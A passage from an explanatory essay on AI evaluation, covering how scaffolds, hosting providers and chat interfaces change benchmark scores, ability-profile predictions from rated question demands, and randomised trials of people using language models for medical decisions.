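*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some of the largest score differences between scaffolds. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the problems with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34 per cent with HAL Generalist. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. On the full benchmark, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

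Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a much smaller effect. They compared coding scaffolds on the same tasks, and a given model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. However, one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

The choice of scaffolds probably explains much of the disagreement. HAL Generalist is meant for tasks of every kind, so the 34-point gaps compare a coding tool with a general one. Vats and Golev compared only programs made for coding, which is closer to the choice a software company faces. Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score on simulated shop enquiries by up to 27 points, but each score came from only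 15 tasks, and repeating one run unchanged moved its score by 13 points.

The model still matters a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published scores, notes that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. Published scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the scaffold. Better models may also depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran each model under seven scaffolds, and on one set of tasks, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.57). That comparison included only seven models, so it is only a hint, though Epoch AI also reports that scaffolds have larger effects on weaker models.

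A different scaffold can change how models rank as well as their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests agents that use websites. The second figure is uncertain (0.004 to 0.577), but even at the top of that range, a different scaffold could easily put a different model first.

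### One open-weight model, many hosts

Every host of gpt-oss-120b starts from the same published parameters. The table shows six hosts. The first two columns give the AIME scores that Artificial Analysis published in August 2025, before and after some hosts repaired faults, as Willison recorded them. The last column, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* in late 2026, gives a combined score for tool use, hard science questions and recall from long documents, as a percentage of what the official weights achieve on the company's own machines.

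| Host | AIME, first results | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Share of reference accuracy, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% | 78% |

Of the 15 hosts in the 2026 comparison, ten reached at least 97 per cent of the reference. The table shows that a host's good score in mathematics in 2025 did not guarantee full accuracy on a broader set of tests a year later. It doesn't show that Together AI got worse or Amazon got better, because the AIME scores and the later index measure different things.

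The same model can score differently on different hosts, mostly for mundane reasons. Software agents depend on tool calls, which a host has to read and format exactly as the model learnt to write them. Artificial Analysis found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on a test of tool calls, compared with 37 per cent for the reference. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and found that some hosts returned empty answers, cut answers short, or rejected requests because they were overloaded. Newer models fared noticeably worse than established ones.

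Epoch AI retried up to three times, then scored such errors as wrong answers. This is correct for a customer choosing a host, because she needs an answer and hasn't got one. It would be wrong in a test of the neural network, because an error message isn't an attempt at the question. Epoch AI doesn't normally count errors this way when it reports a model's score.

Some hosts serve a different model. CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open-weight models, had the lowest AIME score in August 2025, at 36.7 per cent. Compression changes the parameters, so on Harding and Sharadin's account its product was a new model. Other hosts are less open about what they serve. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to everyday questions, and its method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of cases. Of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched their advertised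 names. One of the other four seemed to have its reasoning switched off, and another, offered as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, appeared to be Google's Gemma 4. Its provider denied this, and the endpoint soon disappeared from the site.

Hosts that run the same model honestly and with perfect accuracy may still offer different services. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that hosts of the same models differed in speed, error reporting and maximum input length. If a law firm's contracts are longer than the host's limit, the system can't summarise them, even if the model itself could do it well.

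### The chat window and the API

Evaluators mostly test models through APIs, while hundreds of millions of people use chat products. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether API results carry over to chat products. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface, within seconds of each other. They asked each question five times, each time in a new chat, with memory and personalisation off. They also turned off web search and other tools, and if they couldn't turn search off, they told the model not to use it.

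All seven systems did worse in the chat window than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for one version of Gemini 3 Flash to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. Results on individual tests varied far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower in the chat window on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, but scores on some other tests were higher in the chat window.

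The systems' rankings through the API only partly matched their rankings as chat products, with an average correlation of 0.52. Where the systems' scores were far apart, the two rankings were almost the same (0.96). On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92 and 96 per cent, the API ranking barely predicted the chat ranking (0.11).

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat window. Adding system prompts that people had published as the products' own made the answers about as inconsistent as in the chat window but didn't change the gap in accuracy. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference. So an outside researcher can't reproduce the gap with the available controls. Companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat window, so the cause may even be a different network. That uncertainty weakens any conclusion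 about what system prompts or filters do to a model, but it hardly affects the practical conclusion that an API score is an unreliable substitute for a test of the product.

### Faults and updates

A product can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults in the infrastructure that served its models. These faults had made Claude worse for some users since early August.

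The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8 per cent of requests until a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected far more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Customers who used the model through Amazon or Google were barely affected.

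The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a word of Thai. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround for another problem had been preventing this fault without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because it thought it had solved the other problem properly.

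Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake. A rare fault also has little effect on a test score. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, it will affect about 8 questions in a test of 1,000. Even if the model gets all 8 wrong, a score of 90 per cent will drop by less than one point, which is within the range of chance variation.

The faults of spring 2026 came from the product around the model. Besides lowering the default effort, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April, Anthropic also added a system prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later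 found that one such line lowered performance on one test by 3 per cent. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. The API was unaffected, so API benchmarks would not have shown any of these faults.

A deployment-specific claim therefore needs a date, and a change to any of the conditions in the table is a reason to repeat the test. The cinema app's owner can rerun her file of labelled comments whenever the developer announces a new version, and occasionally between announcements. The number of comments she needs depends on the size of the drop she wants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 87 per cent, she would need about 1,770 comments per test if she drew new ones each time. If she uses the same comments before and after the update, and 5 per cent of the answers change from right to wrong while 2 per cent change from wrong to right, she needs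 about 600.

### Same conditions or best conditions?

Buyers also want to know which of two models is better, and evaluators disagree about how to set the conditions for a fair comparison.

Some evaluators test every model under the same conditions. HELM, a large benchmark collection from 2022, used the same prompts for all models and deliberately avoided "model-specific incantations". Its creators regarded prompts as user behaviour and hoped that future models would all respond well to the same wording. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* similarly recommends that evaluators keep the scaffold (the software around the model) the same whenever they compare models, so that nobody credits a model with an advantage that came from its scaffold.

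Harding and Sharadin think testing models under identical conditions is unfair. They imagine that Kevin has a rival, Elyna, who can also spot forged vases, but perhaps only while humming show tunes. If we tested both in silence, we would treat them equally but learn nothing about her ability. Models differ in training and architecture, so one set of conditions will hold some of them back more than others. An evaluator should look for the conditions under which each model does best, and exclude prompts that give the answer away, using the test for trying. They reply that HELM's argument confuses what a model can do with what its users can do.

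In rough outline, METR chooses a scaffold for a model, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then measures the model's time horizon on separate tasks.

Keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks matters because the conditions that score highest may have done so partly by chance. Suppose ten prompts all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and an evaluator tries each on 200 questions. If chance affects each score separately, the highest score will typically be about 84 per cent. A developer who tries 100 prompts on its own model and 3 on a competitor's therefore gives its own model more chances at a lucky score, as well as more chances to find a better prompt. The test for trying doesn't detect this, since the model is attempting the questions. Choosing prompts on practice tasks removes the advantage from luck, but the developer would also have to search equally for both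 models to remove the advantage from finding better prompts.

Locking the scaffold doesn't make a comparison neutral either, because someone has to choose the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks. The Kimi model did best with the same scaffold on all three, but for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek the best scaffold depended on the benchmark. A buyer also couldn't assume that the scaffold from a model's own developer would work best.

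Epoch AI accepts using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what is possible at the frontier. Comparing models takes more care than using one standard scaffold, because the same models can rank very differently depending on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing with several scaffolds to support a claim about the network, and reporting how much the conclusions change between them.

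A company that wants to buy a working system has a simpler problem, because it doesn't have to separate the network from the scaffold. It can compare the combinations it could run, and Vats and Golev suggest choosing among them by pass rate within a limit on tokens and waiting time. HELM's view of prompts suits this case well, provided that the prompts come from the company's own staff, since a score from prompts they wouldn't use is of no use to them.

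## Can a model's general abilities predict how it will do in a new setting?

The main practical argument for measuring a model's general abilities is that they should allow predictions when a company can't test the model directly on its task, because the product has no users yet or no benchmark covers the job. A company that can run its own queries through a finished product has little need to know what the model can do in general. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare the problem to the high jump. An athlete's record of clearing 85 per cent of her jumps means little to someone who doesn't know how high the bars were. But anyone who knows that she can clear two metres and no more can predict how she will do at a height she has never tried.

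Kittle's driver Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads, so she can also drive on roads that are easier in every respect. To reason the same way about a model, an evaluator needs a list of the ways tasks differ and a method for measuring each.

### Rating the questions, then the model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it (its "volume"). Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. A nineteenth rating records how unlikely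 a guess is to be right.

Rating volume separately prevents the common mistake of assuming that a longer exercise requires more quantitative reasoning because models fail it more often. An exercise might contain ten easy additions and count as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets 95 per cent of single additions right would pass that exercise only about 60 per cent of the time, although the exercise requires no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition.

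Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The next step is to run a model on all the questions and see how its success falls as one demand rises. A question that needs a little chemistry and a lot of algebra would confuse the result for chemistry. At each level, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a curve much like the one METR uses for time horizons, with the demand level *d* in place of the logarithm of human time:

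$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

Here *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, but it will still fail many questions at level 4.

An ability level should depend less on the mix of questions than a benchmark score does. Llama got 62 per cent of the selected science questions right. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, Llama's score would drop below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. This is an easy case because the added questions are copies. New questions at level 5 would leave the estimate unchanged only if they were about as hard for the model as the old ones, which depends on how well the ratings capture what makes a question hard.

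Profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues discuss a small reasoning model with ability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It gets 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, where a typical problem demands level 2 in quantitative and level 1 in logical reasoning, but 13.3 per cent on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5. GPQA's science questions demand less reasoning than a second, easier olympiad set, but the model does slightly worse on them (59.1 per cent against 61.8 per cent) because they also demand scientific knowledge.

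### Two models for a refund desk

An online shop wants a model to work out refunds on discounted orders. A typical query has a demand of 2 for verbal comprehension and 3 for quantitative reasoning. The shop can choose between two models with the same average ability. Each percentage below is calculated from the formula with *k* = 1.5, as if only one demand mattered.

| Model | Comprehension | Chance of success | Quantitative reasoning | Chance of success |
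|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 98% | 2.5 | 32% |
| B | 3.5 | 90% | 3.5 | 68% |

If the outcome depends on the weaker match between ability and demand, A will get 32 per cent of refunds right and B 68 per cent. But if a strength can make up for a weakness, the evaluator should average the gaps between ability and demand. The average gap is one level for both models, so each should get 82 per cent right.

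The first assumption is more plausible here, because understanding a complaint perfectly doesn't help with subtracting a discount. But the choice between A and B depends on which rule is right, and the profiles alone can't show that. One remedy, based on the profiles, is to have the shop's till do most of the arithmetic. If that lowered the quantitative demand to 1, both models would have a 90 per cent chance of success, judging by their weaker match.

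### How accurate are the predictions?

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models instead of choosing a rule for combining abilities. Each predictor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It uses a question's 19 demand ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. It doesn't use the model's ability levels, so its success is direct evidence for the demand ratings and only indirect evidence for the ability profiles.

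They compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other is a language model fine-tuned to make these predictions. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which measures how well it separates the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

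| Predictor | Questions from familiar tasks | Tasks left out of training | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 because it assigns the same chance to every question. The ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, though training with them takes four seconds instead of 300 hours. They do clearly better on new benchmarks, where their probabilities were also off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

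This is good evidence that ratings of general demands carry over to unfamiliar questions. The predictions are much less reliable for single queries. An AUROC of 0.747 means that if you pick one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gives the wrong one the higher chance of success about a quarter of the time. The predictions were also worse for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 (0.71), than for GPT-4o (0.83).

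Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the questions. The 20 benchmarks don't cover every combination of demands, and few questions are too hard for a model like o1. They propose a second rubric to divide questions at level 5 and above into finer levels, up to 10. Current models are far stronger than o1, so predictions about them would need many more hard questions.

### Abilities inferred from thousands of models

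Zhou and colleagues decided in advance which abilities to measure. Researchers can instead infer abilities from patterns in the scores by using factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability, or factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, combines factor analysis with scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models get larger. Factor analysis ignores size, so the "ability" it finds may be little more than the number of parameters. Existing methods based on scaling laws make no allowance for the peculiarities of each test, so a confusing answer format can distort the ability estimates. Kearns's structured capabilities model addresses both problems with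 two equations:

$$f_{jk} = w_k \ln n_j + u_{jk} \qquad\qquad b_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik}\, f_{jk} + e_{ij}$$

The left equation comes from scaling laws and relates model *j*'s ability *k* to its number of parameters, *n*, with a remainder *u* for whatever size doesn't explain. The right equation comes from factor analysis and treats the score on test *i* as a weighted sum of abilities plus an error *e* specific to that test. Kearns first transforms the scores to account for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy.

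Kearns fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Including the language models' size doesn't seem to have split the dominant factor, because factor analysis of the transformed scores without size gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent.

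Kearns also tested predictions by leaving out one task at a time and estimating abilities from the other 18. The structured model's average squared error on the transformed scores was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing scaling-law method and 3.561 for model size alone. The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). About 70 per cent of the difference came from a single task, on which both methods did badly.

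The test also did not involve a wholly new setting. Kearns used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task, from about 3,500 models, to estimate how much the task drew on each ability, and then predicted the highest 20 per cent. This method could help a developer forecast how its next model will do on an established test, but a company with a new product has no results from 3,500 other models to start from.

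Factors also depend on which models are in the sample. In a later essay, Zhou and colleagues, writing as the ADeLe Team, point out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models share or all lack, because it uses only differences between models. They note that one analysis of language models found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. Kearns has similar doubts about treating language models as a population, since developers may release only those that do well in internal tests.

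A factor may also describe a population of models well but an individual model badly. Larger models tend to be better at both history and algebra, so the two may appear as a single factor. If a developer trains a small model intensively on algebra, its algebra scores will raise its level on that factor and make it look better at history than it is. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each model's profile from that model's results alone.

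### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues took the idea closest to deployment. They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions, with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rating the questions' demands. They also asked employees what their work required. Each respondent chose the five activities most important to their job, such as problem solving or building rapport, and divided 100 points among the five mental abilities that mattered most for each activity. After quality checks, the data covered 410 people and 18 activities.

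A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its abilities, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second, largely because employees valued much the same core abilities in nearly every activity. An employer choosing among these systems would therefore have made the same choice using a single overall score. The profiles may be more useful for deciding which activities to try first. At one company, which supplied 35 of the respondents, communicating and researching looked most promising.

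Nobody checked these scores against work the systems had done. Prunty and colleagues instead simulated 20 models with known abilities, generated their answers, and tried to work out the abilities from those answers. They recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) and ranked pairs of simulated models correctly about 90 per cent of the time. But they used the same equations to generate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows only that the method works if those equations are right. They also used the simulation to decide how far one ability can make up for another, choosing the setting that worked best. As the refund desk example shows, a wrong choice can make an unsuitable model look as good as a suitable one.

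The points measure how important an ability is to a job, but success depends on the level of that ability the job requires. A cashier might give most of her points to arithmetic even though every sum she does is easy. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe the scores as comparative, and recommend using them to choose what to pilot, not to replace a pilot. They would prefer to rate real workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions, but most jobs have no collection of tasks to rate.

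### What the ratings leave out

The ratings describe the question, not the product in which someone asks it. If two hosts ran the same model, they would get the same prediction for the same question, even if one cut off the model's reasoning before it could answer. A profile therefore describes a model under the conditions in which evaluators tested it. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they profiled standalone models, while many companies deploy agents whose tools and external memory make up for the model's weaknesses.

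The ratings also cover only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, argues for testing both. A model that can easily sort a customer's comment may fail by thanking the customer instead, and no rating of the comment's difficulty would predict this.

Some demands are hard to rate consistently. Prunty and colleagues dropped two of their original 18 abilities because GPT-4o and Gemini barely agreed on how to rate them. One was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which an agent needs if it has to chase an unpaid invoice next Tuesday.

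It is also unclear how well difficulty for people matches difficulty for a model. Zhou and colleagues designed the levels so that, as a rule of thumb, each step up divides the share of people who would succeed by a constant factor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aims to replace this rule with estimates of how many people in the world could answer each question. That would give the levels a clearer meaning, but two questions that differ in difficulty for people may still be equally hard for a model. Fithian found that models do about as well on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones.

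Individual failures are also harder to predict in a narrow product. Benchmark questions range from trivial to extremely hard, which makes successes and failures easier to tell apart. But nearly all the comments in the cinema app would get the same low ratings, so the predictor would give them nearly the same chance of success. It might estimate the overall success rate well and still fail to pick out the sarcastic or Welsh comments that the model gets wrong.

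Zhou and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say that other researchers can add rubrics for missing abilities and for propensities, and that their 2025 study covers only text. They also argue that evaluators must fix the problems with ordinary benchmarks before they can reliably assess models in the real world. This is a fair reason to start with benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the predictions hold in real-world use.

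### Testing the predictions in use

To find out, researchers would have to test several models in several products. They would measure each model's abilities with benchmark questions, rate the demands of a sample of each product's queries, and record their predictions before seeing any results. They would then count successes as the product's owner does, treating refusals and cut-off answers as failures. For a product with no users yet, someone would have to guess the queries, and the study would need to measure how much this reduces the accuracy of the predictions.

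The predictions would also have to beat simpler methods. If a model handles about 80 per cent of a product's queries correctly, a random sample of 100 labelled queries will estimate its success rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A product owner who can collect and label that sample in an afternoon has little reason to use a profile that is no more accurate. A profile would be more valuable if it could predict which queries will fail, so the study should report the AUROC within each product as well as the error in the predicted overall success rate.

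The most informative cases would be ones where ability profiles and overall scores rank models differently. If the profiles predicted that a model with a lower average would do better at the refund desk, and it did, that would be evidence for measuring abilities separately. A study where the best model overall also came first in every product could not provide this evidence, however accurate its predictions were.

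## Does what a model can do alone carry over to the people who use it?

A hospital that buys a model wants its nurses to make better decisions, and a government that fears a model wants to know what a criminal could do with it. Both are interested in user ability claims, which have the form "U is able to do X using M", where U is a person or group of people and M is a model or deployed system. Even a highly realistic test of M alone does not measure what U can do with it.

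Suppose an auctioneer can phone Kevin, who reliably spots forged Ming vases. She may still sell a forgery because she described the vase badly, asked only how old it was, or didn't believe his answer. So Kevin's ability to spot forgeries doesn't imply that she can spot them with his help. The two of them may also succeed where Kevin alone would fail. Suppose he were less expert and couldn't pick out the one forgery among 50 vases, but could always narrow it down to three. An auctioneer who can afford three laboratory tests, but not 50, could then find the forgery with his help, although neither of them could find it alone.

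If the auctioneer is an expert, she can spot forgeries using Kevin because she can already spot them without him. A user ability claim can therefore be true even if the model doesn't help. People usually want to know the uplift, which is the difference the model makes to what its users achieve. Measuring uplift requires a control group of similar people who do the same task without the model, and the best trials assign people or tasks to the two conditions at random.

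The user affects the result when she turns her problem into a prompt and again when she decides what to do with the response. The success condition applies to what she does in the end, so a perfect answer that she ignores counts as a failure.

### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

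The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group had to use GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full text of every scenario directly to the models.

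| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did, but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high.

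Information got lost in both directions between users and models. When users described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then left many of the correct suggestions they received out of their final answers. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of conversations, but fewer than 34.5 per cent of its users' final answers included one. Users therefore included a relevant condition in at most about half of the cases where GPT-4o had mentioned one.

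Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Users had some reason to distrust the models, because their advice could be inconsistent. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

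The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap for naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists. A user who copied out everything the model suggested would have scored about two-thirds without understanding any more about the illness. The question about what to do next avoids this problem because everyone had to choose one of five options. The gap there was much smaller. The models alone answered correctly 56 per cent of the time and users about 43 per cent, and for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant.

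The scenarios and the scoring were the same in both conditions, so the main difference was that a person now worked through the scenario with the model. When a technical fault stopped GPT-4o and Llama 3 from responding, the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. This made the trial more favorable to the models than real use would be, because a claim about a deployed service would have to account for those failures.

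### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of about 60 per cent. But in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded on that scenario. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how users did.

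The researchers also repeated the trial with a language model playing each patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Their choices also varied much less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

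The simulation hardly showed which scenarios people find hard, information that could have made it useful despite overestimating everybody's success. For every 10 points by which simulated patients did better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing what to do, and no better at naming conditions. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship is possible. Still, an evaluator who replaces users with a model should first check that the model makes the same mistakes as real users.

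The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would score higher on medical exams, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit. The models alone already scored close to 100 per cent at naming conditions, so more medical knowledge can't close much of the gap between the models and the people using them. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and explained which suggestion was most likely might close much of it.

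### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they might get more out of a model. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

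The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, GPT-4's estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, run three times on the cases, had a median score of 92 per cent. Its adjusted advantage over physicians without it was 16 points, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

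*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It also notes that nobody tested why the physicians did so much worse than the model. They may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Inexperience is another possibility, since 16 of the 25 physicians who were given GPT-4 had previously used it less than once a month or not at all.

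Part of the gap may come from differences in the prompts. The researchers refined their prompt before testing GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so the comparison is partly between a carefully chosen prompt and typical ones.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, set out how physicians would use the model instead of leaving them to work it out. They gave a customised GPT-4 a system prompt for working with doctors, and told 70 physicians to paste in the whole case. In one group, the physicians saw the model's analysis before answering. In the other, they answered first, pasted in their answers with the case, and could revise them after seeing a comparison of the model's analysis with their own. The cases and the scoring were the same as in the earlier trial.

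Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 per cent. The second group first answered without AI and scored 75 per cent, then scored 82 after seeing the analysis. The first group's result is more convincing because it comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups. Some physicians in the second group might have improved just by looking at the case again.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5 per cent of the time with the model's help and 37.2 per cent without it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1 per cent of the time.

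One way to compare these results is to ask how much of the model's advantage reached the doctors. If *u*₀ is the doctors' score without the model, *u_M* their score with it, and *m* the model's score alone, the share carried over is

$$\frac{u_M - u_0}{m - u_0}$$

| Set-up | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, used freely | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
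| Customised GPT-4, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Customised GPT-4, model answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares are approximate. Everett and colleagues give the model's score as 87 per cent in their results but 90 per cent in their abstract, and using the higher figure would lower their two shares to 47 and 67 per cent. The confidence interval for the first row runs from slight harm to a gain of about half the model's advantage.

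Even so, the improvement from the first row to the next two is hard to attribute to the model knowing more medicine, since GPT-4 alone did no better in the second trial than in the first. The redesigned procedure is a likely cause. Familiarity may also have helped, because a year later more of the physicians used AI regularly. The kidney trial shows that a stronger model doesn't eliminate the gap. Its control group had no other reference sources, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in a hospital.

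A doctor's answers can also influence the model's, which makes the model less useful as a second opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the conversations suggested that it didn't always do so.

### Microsoft's simulated diagnosis

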